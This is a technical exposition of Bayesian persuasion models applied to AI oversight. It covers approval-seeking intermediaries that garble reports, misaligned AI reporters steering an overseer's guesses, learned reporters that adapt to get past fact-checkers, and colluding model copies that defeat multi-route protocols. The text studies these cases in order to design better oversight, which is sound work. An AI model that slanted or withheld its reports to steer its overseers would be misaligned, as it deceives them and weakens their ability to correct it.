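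This makes intermediaries hard to audit. An auditor who compares the report an intermediary received with the version it passed on may find no difference, even though the reporter wrote the whole report to avoid what the intermediary would have removed. Similarly, when a developer publishes an evaluator's report without redactions, the evaluator may have written it to avoid them.

#### An example with two different effects

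Arieli and colleagues plot the indirect utilities as curves in a two-state example. At a prior of 0.5, a reporter with direct access to the overseer would induce the beliefs 0.2 and 0.8 with equal probability. With the intermediary, this pair fails the test because part of the intermediary's curve lies above the line between the two points. The best pair that passes is 0.14 and 0.8. The reporter would prefer to raise the lower belief toward 0.2, but any increase from 0.14 would put part of the curve above the line again.

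The overseer gains from this change. The beliefs 0.14 and 0.8 now occur about 45% and 55% of the time. The new report is strictly more informative than the old one, because relabelling one in twelve "high" signals as "low" would recreate the old report, but no relabelling of the old report would recreate the new one. By Blackwell's result, no overseer is worse off with the new report, whatever the stakes. The reporter has to be more precise because the intermediary would have blurred a vaguer report.

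At a prior of 0.25, the same intermediary has the opposite effect. Without it, the reporter would still induce beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, since the same line is the highest at every prior between them. With it, the reporter's best choice at any prior up to 0.3 is to reveal nothing. An overseer therefore can't tell from an intermediary's bias alone whether removing it would bring more information or less, and needs to do the whole calculation, including the prior.

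### An honest reporter behind a biased intermediary

In the running example, suppose a fully informed reporter wants the overseer to make as many correct decisions as possible but must report through the approval-seeking intermediary. Without the intermediary, the reporter would reveal every state, and the overseer would always decide correctly.

Full disclosure produces the beliefs 0 and 1. On the intermediary's step graph, the line between these points has a height of 0.5 at the belief 0.5, while the step has a height of 1. Because the line is below the step there, the pair fails, and the intermediary gains by mixing the signals. Full disclosure tells the intermediary every state, so it can apply its best rule from the first calculation. The overseer then holds only the beliefs 0 and 0.5, and accuracy falls from 100% to 70%.

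The reporter can't prevent this by withholding information. Any pair with one belief below 0.5 and the other above it also fails, because the line reaches a height of 1 only at its upper end. If the intermediary lets through a report that leads to any approvals, the approved systems must have a belief of exactly 0.5, where approving is no better than rejecting. Accuracy is 70% whatever the reporter announces. The reporter can change only the number of approvals, from 60 with full disclosure to none if it discloses nothing.

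The same method works for an imperfect reporter. Take the monitor from the first section, which flags 90% of unsafe systems and 20% of safe ones. An overseer who sees the flags directly approves the 31 unflagged systems in every hundred, 24 of which are safe, and makes 87 correct decisions. An approval-seeking intermediary would start with those 31 and add flagged systems until only half of the pile was safe. If it adds a share $s$ of the flagged systems, the condition is

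$$\frac{0.24 + 0.06s}{0.31 + 0.69s} = 0.5,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.30$. The overseer approves about 52 systems and is again right 70% of the time. Replacing this monitor with a perfect one would raise approvals from 52 to 60 and leave accuracy at 70%. As long as this intermediary controls the report, it alone benefits from money spent on better tests.

#### Yes-or-no decisions and graded ones

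Theorem 3.2 assumes that the intermediary's indirect utility is continuous, but a step function is not continuous. The same problem arises whenever the overseer chooses from a short list of options, because its choice jumps when its belief crosses a threshold. At a jump, the intermediary may have no best rule. For example, if the overseer rejects systems when its belief is exactly 0.5, the intermediary wants that belief to be as little above 0.5 as possible, but there is no smallest number above 0.5.

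Arieli and colleagues deal with this in an appendix by requiring only that each party's choice give it a payoff within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The reporter can then use any report that the intermediary cannot gain more than $\varepsilon$ by garbling. This hardly changes the running example. If the intermediary ignores gains of up to one approval per hundred systems, the overseer makes at most one more correct decision per hundred.

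What the intermediary passes on depends as much on the jump as on its bias. Suppose instead that the overseer can choose any level of deployment between 0 and 1 and sets it equal to its belief that the system is safe. If the intermediary gains in proportion to that level, its indirect utility is linear in the overseer's belief. Garbling can't change the average belief, so it can't change the average level of deployment either. The intermediary wants deployment as much as before but gains nothing by garbling, so under the tie-breaking convention it passes on everything.

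This result is fragile because it depends on the intermediary being indifferent about how much it passes on. If each further step of deployment is worth slightly less to the intermediary than the last, its indirect utility is concave and it passes on nothing. If each step is worth more, it strictly prefers to pass on everything. An overseer should therefore find out how the intermediary's revenue or credit grows with scale before relying on staged deployment to get more information from it.

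### An intermediary on the overseer's side

If the intermediary shares the overseer's interests, its indirect utility in the running example is the chance of a correct decision, $\max(q, 1-q)$. The graph of this function is V-shaped, so every line segment joining two of its points lies on or above it, and every pair passes the test. The same is true in any decision problem, because each action's expected payoff is linear in the overseer's belief and the overseer always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The indirect utility is therefore a maximum of linear functions, which is convex.

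Such an intermediary passes on whatever it receives. When the reporter is honest, accuracy is 100%. When the reporter seeks approval, the intermediary can pass on only the beliefs 0 and 0.5, and accuracy is 70%. Because the intermediary can only remove information, it cannot correct a report that is already slanted.

#### A fact-checker with its own evidence

A friendly intermediary can help if it has evidence of its own. *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication* (Murra-Anton and Serrano, 2023) models a sponsor who wants voters to pass a bill and a news outlet that does its own research and then advises the voters. The version in the Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design (2025) uses a hiring committee that reads an adviser's letter and checks the candidate's file. The intermediary has the same payoffs as the overseer. Its evidence is noisy, and the errors in it are independent of what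 the reporter says, given the state. The reporter and the intermediary choose their rules simultaneously and commit to them.

In every equilibrium, the overseer's expected payoff is what it would be if the intermediary ignored the reporter and used only its own evidence. The payoff can't be lower, because the intermediary can always ignore the reporter, and it can't be higher, because the reporter could then recommend approving more bad cases. For instance, if the intermediary trusted the reporter completely, the reporter would recommend approving everything, and the intermediary would have to rely on its own evidence.

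Their model has two equally likely states, and the overseer gains $x$ by approving a good case and loses 1 by approving a bad one. With $x = 3/7$, the trade-off is the same as in the running example. Let $a$ be the share of safe systems that pass the intermediary's own test and $b$ the share of unsafe systems that pass it. The overseer's accuracy is then

$$0.7 + \max(0,\; 0.3a - 0.7b),$$

unless the test is so bad that reversing its verdicts would help. Some informative tests are therefore worth nothing. A monitor that passes 80% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones does better than chance, but a system that passes it is safe with a probability of only 0.46, which is too low for approval.

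Murra-Anton and Serrano also consider a reporter who doesn't expect an intermediary. This reporter uses the ordinary persuasion rule and recommends all 30 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones. The intermediary then only has to sort those 60, and any informative test improves the result. The table gives correct decisions per hundred systems for two monitors.

| Intermediary's own monitor | Monitor without a reporter | Reporter unaware of the intermediary | Reporter aware of it |
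|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of unsafe and 20% of safe systems | 87 | 91 | 87 |
| Flags 60% of unsafe and 20% of safe systems | 70 | 82 | 70 |

A trial run on reports written before anyone knew about the fact-checker would therefore overstate its value. For the weaker monitor, the whole apparent benefit would disappear once the reporter adapted. A learned reporter could adapt in this way if later training rewards it for getting past the check.

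Who holds the evidence also matters. If the reporter has it and there is no intermediary, the overseer gains nothing from it, however accurate it is, because the reporter can adjust its recommendations to cancel the effect. In equilibrium, an intermediary simply relays the reporter's recommendation only if the intermediary's own evidence is worthless.

The independence assumption is hard to meet with AI systems. A monitor that reads only the transcript an agent wrote can be wrong in the same cases where the agent's report is wrong, and the formula would then overstate how much the monitor adds. Rerunning the tests, or reading logs that the agent cannot edit, comes closer to meeting the assumption.

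### How much a misaligned reporter leaves for the overseer

Without an intermediary, the overseer depends on what the reporter chooses to reveal. In the running example, this did not help the overseer, but there was only one fact to learn. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study an AI reporter that knows many facts. The state is a string of $n$ bits, each of which could represent whether a system passes a particular safety check. The overseer guesses every bit and scores one point for each correct guess. The AI sees the whole string and commits to a reporting rule that the overseer knows. Its goal is to make the overseer guess 1 ("passes") as often as possible.

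Let $p_i$ be the prior probability that bit $i$ is 1. Without a report, the overseer guesses the likelier value of each bit and expects to score

$$R_0 = \sum_i \max(p_i,\, 1-p_i).$$

Let $R_{\max}$ be the highest score the overseer can expect under any rule that is optimal for the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

$$R_{\max} \le \frac{n + R_0}{2}.$$

The report can therefore close at most half the gap between the overseer's unaided score and a perfect one. Since guessing from the prior gets at least half the bits right, $R_{\max}$ is at most 1.5 times $R_0$.

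#### Why the limit holds

The proof first shows that the overseer and the AI compete for a limited total score. The overseer gets a point for each correct guess, and the AI gets a point for each guess of 1. If the true bit is 1, they earn at most two points between them. If it is 0, they earn exactly one, which goes to the overseer if the guess is 0 and to the AI if the guess is 1. Their combined expected score is therefore at most $n + P$, where $P = \sum_i p_i$ is the expected number of ones.

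It remains to show that the AI can always take a large part of this total. One rule available to it is to draw a second string at random from the prior and announce both strings without revealing which is real. The overseer considers them equally likely, so it is willing to guess 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. For bit $i$ this happens with probability

$$1 - (1-p_i)^2 = 2p_i - p_i^2.$$

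No rule can make the overseer guess 1 on bit $i$ with a probability above $m_i = \min(1, 2p_i)$, by the same argument that capped approvals at 60%. Some algebra shows that $2p_i - p_i^2$ is always at least halfway between $p_i$ and $m_i$. With $M = \sum_i m_i$, the AI's best rule must therefore earn it at least $(M+P)/2$, and the overseer gets at most what is left:

$$n + P - \frac{M+P}{2} = n - \frac{M-P}{2}.$$

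For each bit, $m_i - p_i$ equals $\min(p_i, 1-p_i)$, the chance that the overseer's unaided guess is wrong. So $M - P = n - R_0$, and substituting this gives the bound.

#### A ceiling on the gain

The factor of 3/2 limits how much the overseer can gain, but the overseer may gain nothing. In the running example of a single bit with $p = 0.3$, the bound allows a score of 0.85, but the overseer gets 0.7, the same as without a report. The only guarantee is that the overseer won't do worse than without a report. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains that an overseer in the classical model can always ignore the signal and take its default action. $R_{\max}$ is also an optimistic measure, because when several rules are equally good for the AI, it uses the one that is best for the overseer.

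If the facts are independent, the gain is zero no matter how many there are. The AI can apply the best one-bit rule to each bit separately and earn the full $M$, which leaves the overseer with $n + P - M = R_0$. With ten independent checks that each have a 30% chance of passing, the overseer expects to get seven right with or without the report.

The overseer gains little when the results of the checks are nearly independent. Suppose every combination of results is at least $1-\eta$ times as likely as it would be if the results were independent with the same individual probabilities. The overseer then gains at most $\eta n$ correct guesses, where $n$ is the number of checks. With ten checks and $\eta = 0.05$, the gain is at most half a guess.

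Correlation can help the overseer because the AI has to slant all the bits with one message, and a message that is ideal for one bit may reveal another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which only six strings are possible. Five of the bits are 1 with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 2/5, so $R_0$ is 3.1. If the bits were independent, the AI could get 5.8 guesses of 1. The correlations limit it to 5 and raise the overseer's score to 3.9. For example, one of the AI's messages leaves two strings equally likely, 100101 and 100110. The overseer then knows the first four bits, including two zeros that the AI would prefer to hide.

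The ratio in this example is 39/31, or about 1.26. The best possible constant is therefore between 39/31 and 3/2, but Yachbes and Tardos do not determine its exact value. Correlation does not always produce a gain. If all the checks always gave the same result, the string would repeat one fact $n$ times, and the overseer would again learn nothing useful.

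## Arranging several intermediaries

A reporter facing a single intermediary only has to write a report that the intermediary will leave alone. If a second intermediary follows, the first also has to consider what the second will do to a blurred report, and this can lead the first to pass on more than it would if it were the only one.

Arieli and colleagues show this with an example in which the prior is 0.5 and the reporter wants the overseer to learn the state. Acting alone, the first intermediary would blur full information by mixing a third of the "safe" signals with all of the "unsafe" ones. The overseer would then hold a belief of 0.25 with probability 2/3 and a belief of 1 with probability 1/3. But the second intermediary gets nothing when the overseer's belief is 0.25, so it would blur that report further. It leaves an informative report unchanged only if the report produces one belief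 very close to 0 and another very close to 1. Of the outcomes that the second intermediary would leave unchanged, the first prefers full disclosure, so it passes everything on. The second does the same, because full disclosure gives it its highest payoff. Without the second intermediary, the overseer would no longer learn the state.

### Working backwards from the overseer

To calculate what survives a longer chain, number the intermediaries from 1 to $n$ in the order in which they receive the report. Let $\mu$ be a distribution of beliefs, meaning a list of the beliefs that a report leads to and how often each occurs. Let $\mathcal{M}_i$ be the set of distributions that intermediary $i$ and everyone after it would leave alone. Nobody blurs anything after the last intermediary, so $\mathcal{M}_{n+1}$ contains every distribution. The other sets follow one at a time:

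$$\mathcal{M}_i = \{\mu \in \mathcal{M}_{i+1} : \mathbb{E}_\mu[v_i(q)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\nu[v_i(q)] \text{ for every garbling } \nu \text{ of } \mu \text{ in } \mathcal{M}_{i+1}\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the indirect utility of intermediary $i$. In words, intermediary $i$ leaves a report alone if it does not prefer any blurrier version that the later intermediaries would also leave alone. It can ignore the other blurrier versions, because later intermediaries would change them before they reached the overseer.

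By Theorem 4.2 of Arieli and colleagues, the reporter's best equilibrium payoff at prior $p$ is the highest value of $\mathbb{E}_\mu[v_S(q)]$ over all distributions in $\mathcal{M}_1$ whose beliefs average to $p$. A report gets through if it passes each intermediary's affine domination test separately, but some reports that fail a test also get through. In the first example, the beliefs 0 and 1 fail the first intermediary's test.

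### When two signals are too few

Another example has a prior of 0.25 and needs three signals. The reporter gains most when the overseer's belief is 0.5 and gets nothing at 0 or 1. The first intermediary gets a payoff of 1 at a belief of 0.25, 6 at a belief of 1, and nothing at 0 or 0.5. The second intermediary leaves a report unchanged if the overseer beliefs it can produce are all at most 0.5, all at least 0.5, or all among 0, 0.5 and 1.

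The reporter would like to induce the beliefs 0 and 0.5, each half the time. The second intermediary would accept this, but the first would get nothing from it. The first would instead get 1 by erasing the report, which leaves the belief at 0.25. To prevent this, the reporter has to reveal some safe systems outright. If the belief 1 occurs with probability $w$, the first intermediary gets $6w$ by passing the report on, so $w$ must be at least 1/6. A partial blur wouldn't help the first intermediary, because the second would respond by blurring the report further.

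The reporter sets $w$ at exactly 1/6. The beliefs must average 0.25, so the belief 0.5 also occurs 1/6 of the time and the belief 0 occurs the remaining 2/3. The reporter's payoff is then a sixth of its payoff at 0.5. If that is less than its payoff at 0.25, it prefers to reveal nothing. Full disclosure is the only two-signal report that survives, and it earns this reporter nothing.

With one intermediary, we could test a pair of beliefs without knowing how often each occurred. In this chain, the frequencies matter too, since the first intermediary would erase a report with the same three beliefs if the belief 1 occurred less than a sixth of the time. So an overseer can't tell from a report format's categories alone whether it will survive such a chain.

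### Who decides a yes-or-no question

*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) finds that for yes-or-no decisions with two states, a few pivotal intermediaries determine the outcome, however long the chain is. Most parties, like the overseer, want approval if safety is likely enough, although their thresholds may differ. Some want the same decision whatever the facts are. A few, such as a rival hoping a product will fail, may want approval only if safety is unlikely.

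If every party wants approval only above some threshold, the overseer gets full information. The approval-seeking intermediary in the running example breaks this condition because it gains 1 even from an unsafe approval. Suppose a regulator fined it 1.1 for each unsafe approval. It would then lose 0.1 on each one and stop adding unsafe systems to the approved pile. Accuracy would rise from 70% to 100%. A fine of 0.9 would change nothing, because the intermediary would still gain 0.1 from each unsafe approval.

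#### Adding a last reviewer

An overseer who can't change the intermediary's payoffs can put a reviewer after it. Suppose a report goes from an honest, fully informed reporter to the approval-seeking intermediary, then to the reviewer, and then to the overseer. The reviewer can only remove information, and it knows the rules the others have chosen. It considers approving an unsafe system four times as bad as rejecting a safe one, so it wants approval only when the probability of safety is at least 0.8. It gains $q - 0.8$ from approval compared with rejection, where $q$ is the believed probability of safety. The overseer's threshold is still 0.5.

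Without the reviewer, the intermediary would induce beliefs of 0 and 0.5 that a system is safe. If it did the same with the reviewer present, the reviewer would lose 0.3 on every approval and would erase the report, and the overseer would reject everything. The reviewer can get a payoff of zero by erasing the report, so it blocks approvals with an average belief below 0.8. Bayes plausibility then limits approvals to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5% of systems. The intermediary can reach this limit by sending "approve" for every safe system and about 11% of unsafe ones. Out of every hundred systems, the overseer approves 30 safe ones and 7.5 unsafe ones, and accuracy is 92.5%.

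At these beliefs, 0 and 0.8, the reviewer gains nothing and could not gain more by garbling the report, so it is indifferent between passing the report on and erasing it. Under the tie-breaking rule of Arieli and colleagues, it passes the report on. The result hardly depends on that rule, because the intermediary could aim for a belief of 0.81 instead of 0.8. The reviewer would then strictly gain from passing the report on, approvals would be 37.0%, and accuracy would be 93.0%. The overseer is not indifferent, since 0.8 is well above its threshold.

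For a reviewer with threshold $r$ between 0.5 and 1, the approval rate is $0.3/r$ and accuracy is $1.3 - 0.3/r$:

| Reviewer's threshold | Approved, per hundred | Unsafe and approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| 0.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |

The overseer benefits from a reviewer who is stricter than itself. The overseer could announce that it will approve only when its belief is at least 0.8, but if its belief were then 0.6, it would still want to approve. A reviewer with stricter preferences would not want to approve at 0.6.

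#### How strict, and in which place

Mahzoon proves that a stricter last reviewer increases the overseer's payoff, up to a limit, and that adding intermediaries after a well-chosen one does not increase it further. A reviewer who never wants approval blocks everything. If someone earlier in the chain wants approval only when the probability of safety is below 0.9, the reviewer's threshold must also be below 0.9, or the two will never agree on a report that leads to approval.

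The quality of the evidence also limits how strict a reviewer the overseer should choose. Suppose the reporter is the imperfect monitor from the first section. An unflagged system is safe with probability 0.77, so a reviewer with a threshold of 0.8 would erase every report, and accuracy would be 70%. With a threshold of 0.75, accuracy would be about 86%, close to the 87% the overseer would get by reading the flags directly. A slightly too lenient reviewer is therefore better than one whose standard the tests can't meet.

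The reviewer must also come after the approval-seeking intermediary. If it comes before, it knows that the intermediary will add unsafe systems to whatever it passes on until the approved pile is only half safe. The reviewer would lose on those approvals, so it passes on nothing. Approvals fall to zero and accuracy to 70%. The intermediary and the overseer would both be better off with the other order, and nobody would be worse off. (In pure-strategy chains of cheap talk, by contrast, order makes no difference.)

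In the good order, the reviewer never changes a report in equilibrium, so an audit would miss the reviewer's effect, just as it can miss the effect of a single intermediary. If a manager removed the reviewer because it seemed redundant, accuracy would drop back to 70%.

Mahzoon extends the analysis to a state that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with payoffs that are linear in the state. Under some further conditions, the overseer learns only whether the state is above or below a cutoff. Suppose an overseer keeps a system running unless its expected safety score is below 0.4, and an intermediary gains from every shutdown. Alone, the intermediary would recommend shutdown for all scores up to 0.8, because these average 0.4. Adding a last reviewer who wants a shutdown only below 0.3 would move the cutoff to 0.6. Unnecessary shutdowns, those of systems scoring above 0.4,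 would fall from 40% of cases to 20%.

### Two separate routes

In every chain so far, all information must pass through each intermediary. Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020), in *Robust communication on networks*, ask when a reporter and an overseer who cannot talk directly can communicate as if they could, whatever the intermediaries want. They find that this requires two routes with no intermediary in common. If everything passes through one intermediary, it can imitate the messages it would have received in a different state, and the overseer can't tell the difference.

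An overseer that receives a message by three routes and believes the majority may still be unable to identify the true message. Suppose each route has two intermediaries. One intermediary could change the message on the first route in one round, and another could change it on the second route in the next. The overseer would then receive three different messages, with only the third one true. It could receive the same three if the first were true and intermediaries on the other two routes had lied. Majority voting works with five routes, but two routes are enough if messages can travel in both directions.

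In the simplest case, with one intermediary on each route, the reporter gives the message to both intermediaries together. In each of the next five rounds, each intermediary repeats it to the reporter and the overseer together and adds a new random key. If one of them misquotes the message, the reporter issues a warning containing the key that came with the misquotation, and the other intermediary forwards it to the overseer, who can check the key. The other intermediary can't invent a warning, because it learns the key only from the reporter's warning. The overseer accepts a message if both intermediaries send it in the same round, or if one sends it three times and no valid warning arrives about the first time.

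This requires that parties can send a message to a chosen group and that each member knows the others received the same message. It also requires that at most one intermediary departs from the protocol in any round, though it can be a different one each time. Two copies of the same language model could easily break this condition, just as they could when acting as paired reporters. The number of rounds also rises quickly, from six in the simplest case to 28 with two intermediaries on each route.

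In the running example, a second route would raise accuracy from 70% to 100% if the reporter is honest. It would not help with an uncommitted reporter who wants every system approved, since even direct cheap talk fails in that case. The closest existing arrangement to this protocol is METR's right to publicly question Anthropic's redactions, which gives the evaluator a second way to reach readers.

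Two routes can also replace the trusted, neutral intermediary that adds noise to cheap talk. The reporter and one intermediary each pick a random number at the same time, and the sum, minus 1 if it exceeds 1, determines the noise. The sum is random as long as at least one of them picks honestly. In a small example with two states and three actions, this raises the overseer's expected payoff from 2 to 2.25. *Communication on networks and strong reliability* (Laclau, Renou and Venel) confirms that two separate routes can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of both direct and mediated communication.

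### Reporters who add to each other's evidence

An overseer may also consult several parties who can each run their own tests. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) studies parties who choose their tests one after another, with each seeing which tests the earlier ones chose. Each can add any information but can't remove what is already there, and the overseer sees all the results.

An example in the 2019 draft of *Sequential Persuasion* shows that the order of the intermediaries can determine how much the overseer learns. Adapted to deployment, the example has an overseer who rejects a system if the probability of safety is below 1/3, allows a limited trial if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and deploys the system fully if it is above 2/3. The developer ranks full deployment first, rejection second and a trial last. A contractor who runs trials ranks a trial first, full deployment second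 and rejection last. The prior probability of safety is 0.5.

If the developer chooses its tests first, it reveals everything, because any remaining uncertainty would let the contractor steer some cases into a trial, the outcome the developer likes least. If the contractor goes first, the developer will add enough information to prevent any trial, so the contractor settles for as much full deployment as possible. The overseer then ends up with beliefs of 0 and 2/3, deploys three quarters of all systems, and is wrong about a third of those.

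Adding a party is guaranteed not to make the outcome less informative only if the new party goes first. Every final belief must be one that no later party wants to refine, and an extra party at the start can only narrow the set of such beliefs. If the new party goes later, the overseer will learn less under some preferences. An overseer who doesn't know the parties' interests should therefore put a new tester at the start. A strict reviewer who can only remove information belongs at the end.

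Li and Norman also find that going back to the parties for rebuttals adds little, since every party except the first might as well speak only once. Choosing tests in sequence never produces a more informative equilibrium than choosing them simultaneously. An overseer could therefore ask all the testers to submit their plans by the same deadline.

### Competing advisers with different goals

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether several misaligned AI advisers can together serve a user as well as an aligned one. Their example is a doctor who consults medical models made by different drug companies. Each model promotes good treatment but also favours its maker's drugs. If every company has a model in the market, these biases cancel out on average.

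The condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's own utility. Let $U_i(a,y)$ be adviser $i$'s utility when the user takes action $a$ in state $y$, and let $u(a,y)$ be the user's. There must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and a constant $c$ for which

$$\left|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

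The advisers all see the same evidence and commit to rules for conducting a conversation. The user knows these rules and shares the advisers' prior. If the user picks the single adviser that serves it best, its expected utility in every equilibrium is within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. The same bound holds if the user talks to all of them, provided that switching to the aligned adviser's rule leads to the same outcome whichever adviser switches. This condition holds if an aligned adviser could bring the user to the best action that everyone's combined evidence supports.

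Two advisers in the running example show how the proof works. Each gains 1 from a correct decision. One also gains 2 from every approval, and the other gains 2 from every rejection. The average of their payoffs is 1 for a correct decision plus a constant, so the condition holds with $\varepsilon = 0$. If the overseer picks one of them and is right with probability $\alpha$, their combined payoff is $2\alpha + 2$. If either switched to full disclosure, the overseer would choose that adviser, and the combined payoff would be 4. When $\alpha$ is below 1, at least one of them would therefore gain by switching, so only full accuracy can be an equilibrium. Either adviser acting alone would leave accuracy at 70%.

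The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose one adviser cares only about approvals and the other only about rejections. No average of their payoffs depends on whether a system is safe, so the theorem does not apply. They would still compete on accuracy. At 80% accuracy, one could offer a rule that approves 50 systems per hundred and the other a rule that approves 10, so whichever adviser lost would offer slightly more accuracy to win the overseer back. This competition ends only at full disclosure, where both rules give 30 approvals.

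If both advisers just want approvals, competition doesn't make their reports more accurate. Both can use the rule that gets 60 systems approved, and neither gains by being more accurate. This assumes that advisers care about the overseer's action and get no reward for being chosen. An overseer who consults models from several developers should check whether any of them would lose from an unsafe approval or gain from a rejection, since adding models with the same interest doesn't help.

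Collina and colleagues also tested how well a weighted average of advisers can match a target. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 reworded prompts to represent imperfectly aligned advisers. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. In a similar test with average human film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% to 75%. Simple averaging did poorly, and on the film ratings it was worse than the best single adviser. The researchers fitted the weights to the target's own ratings, so these tests show only that good weights exist. The theorem requires no more than that, because its proof uses the weights but the overseer never has to.

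In separate simulations of advisers competing to be chosen, limited to a special case that is easy to compute, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Hossain and colleagues showing that, when several parties choose reporting rules simultaneously and independently, finding even one party's best response is computationally hard in general. Real advisers might therefore never reach the equilibrium that the guarantee describes.

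## Deciding how many signals the overseer needs

A report to an overseer can be a flag, a grade, a score or a hundred pages. If there is one overseer making one decision, and the report's designer knows the overseer's preferences, the report only needs to recommend an action. Longer reports become useful when any of these conditions fails.

### Why a recommended action is enough

The first calculation for the running example merged all the signals that led to approval into one. The same step works for every action in any decision problem. An action that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at their average, because expected payoffs are linear in the belief. The overseer therefore acts the same way after the merge. Payoffs depend only on the action and the state, so nobody gains or loses. No rule therefore needs more signals than there are actions.

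The designer also needs no more signals than there are states. If a rule leads to more beliefs than that, the designer can shift how often each one occurs without changing the average belief. Its payoff changes linearly with the shift, so if shifting one way lowers it, shifting the other way raises it. The designer can therefore shift in a direction that doesn't lower its payoff until one signal's frequency reaches zero, then drop that signal. This can lower other parties' payoffs, whereas merging signals that lead to the same action doesn't lower anyone's.

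The designer therefore needs at most as many signals as there are actions or states, whichever is fewer. The running example has two of each, so a flag suffices. (If the intermediary sees only a test grade, the number of grades takes the place of the number of states.)

Suppose an honest monitor sorts a hundred systems, 30 of them safe, into four grades:

| Grade | Systems | Safe systems | Probability of safety |
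|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| B | 15 | 9 | 0.6 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 0.4 |
| D | 60 | 6 | 0.1 |

An overseer with a threshold of 0.5 approves grades A and B and makes 81 correct decisions. A flag that separates A and B from C and D gives the same result. But the flag isn't enough for every threshold. An overseer with a threshold of 0.8 would approve the ten grade-A systems if it saw the grades. With only the flag, it would reject everything, because a system graded A or B is safe with probability 0.72.

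### What one more signal is worth

Often the number of categories is fixed before anyone designs a particular report, as with credit ratings or hygiene scores. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, work out how much a committed designer loses from such a limit. Let $V(k)$ be its best payoff with $k$ signals, on a scale where the worst possible payoff is zero. For any $k$ of at least 2,

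$$V(k+1) - V(k) \;\le\; \frac{2}{k-1}\,V(k).$$

The proof takes the best rule with $k+1$ signals and merges two of them. The designer keeps the payoff from the other signals, and the merged signal contributes at least zero. Each signal is left unmerged in a share $(k-1)/(k+1)$ of the possible pairs, so the average merger preserves at least that share of the total payoff, and some merger does at least as well as the average. Therefore $V(k)$ is at least $(k-1)/(k+1)$ times $V(k+1)$, which rearranges to the bound.

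A third signal can at most triple the designer's payoff, and an eleventh can increase it by at most 22%. Applying the bound repeatedly shows that a two-signal flag always gives the designer at least a tenth of the payoff that five signals would.

For a case that reaches the bound, suppose a system has exactly one of ten equally likely faults. The overseer orders a repair only if it is at least 80% sure which fault is present, and the vendor who writes the diagnosis earns a fee for every repair. With two signals, the vendor can name one fault or recommend no repair. It names that fault whenever it is present, and also in enough other cases that the diagnosis is right only 80% of the time. The overseer then orders repairs in 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, of cases. Each further signal, up to the seventh, lets the vendor name one more fault and adds 12.5 percentage points, so with seven signals the overseer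 orders repairs in 75% of cases.

The eighth signal raises repairs from 75% to 100%, an increase of one third, which is the maximum for $k = 7$. With seven signals, the vendor has to keep one for "no repair", because seven faults account for only 70% of cases and seven diagnoses covering every case could not all be 80% reliable. Eight faults account for 80%, so with eight signals the vendor can name eight faults, spread cases of the other two evenly among those diagnoses, and drop "no repair". Every case then leads to a repair, so a ninth signal earns the vendor nothing more.

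Aybas and Turkel find that, in general, the designer of such a report names the most likely states first. Each new signal is worth no more to the designer than the one before, until one makes the overseer's default action unnecessary. That signal can be worth more than the one before it, and any further signals are worth nothing to the designer. A stricter overseer lowers the designer's payoff for any number of signals and can increase the number of signals that are useful to the designer.

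These results concern the designer's payoff. In the repair example, the overseer is exactly 80% sure each time it orders a repair, so it gains nothing from any of the eight signals. With ten signals, the vendor could identify every fault, but it has no reason to do so. The bound applies to the overseer's payoff only if the report's designer has the same payoff.

### When the intermediary does not know the threshold

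An intermediary may have only a probability distribution over the overseer's threshold. Let $G(q)$ be the probability that the threshold is at most $q$. If the intermediary induces the belief $q$, the overseer approves with probability $G(q)$. $G$ therefore replaces the step function as the intermediary's indirect utility, and concavification works as before.

Suppose the intermediary in the running example doesn't know the overseer's threshold, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with a density that rises linearly to a peak at 0.5 and then falls linearly. The highest line at the prior of 0.3 now joins the beliefs 0 and 0.71. Two signals still suffice because there are only two states, but a system with an "approve" signal now has a 71% chance of being safe, instead of 50%. If the overseer's threshold is 0.5, it approves 42 systems per hundred, 30 of them safe. It makes the right decision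 on 88% of systems, compared with 70% when the intermediary knows its threshold.

The intermediary adds fewer unsafe systems because each one increases the risk that the overseer will refuse the whole pile. An overseer can therefore gain by keeping its threshold private, and in this example it cannot lose. If the intermediary guesses too low a threshold, the overseer rejects everything and is right 70% of the time, as it would be without a report.

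#### Exact bad news and vague good news

When the state is graded and the intermediary is uncertain about the overseer's threshold for approval, a flag can be too coarse even for the intermediary. *Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) studies an overseer who approves if the expected score is above a private threshold. If the density of that threshold has a single peak, the best rule for an approval-seeking party, whatever the prior distribution of scores, is upper censorship, which reveals every score below a cutoff and pools all scores above it. If the density has more than one peak, upper censorship is not the best rule for at least one prior.

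The single peak makes $G$ S-shaped. Where it curves upwards, the intermediary gains by spreading the overseer's beliefs out, so it reveals low scores. Where it curves downwards, the intermediary gains by averaging. If the best cutoff $c$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

$$G(c) = G(m) + g(m)\,(c - m),$$

where $m$ is the average score above the cutoff and $g$ is the density of the threshold. Geometrically, the tangent to $G$ at $m$ meets the curve again at $c$. Raising the cutoff removes the weakest systems from the pool, so they lose the pool's protection, but the pool's average rises and the overseer becomes more likely to approve what remains.

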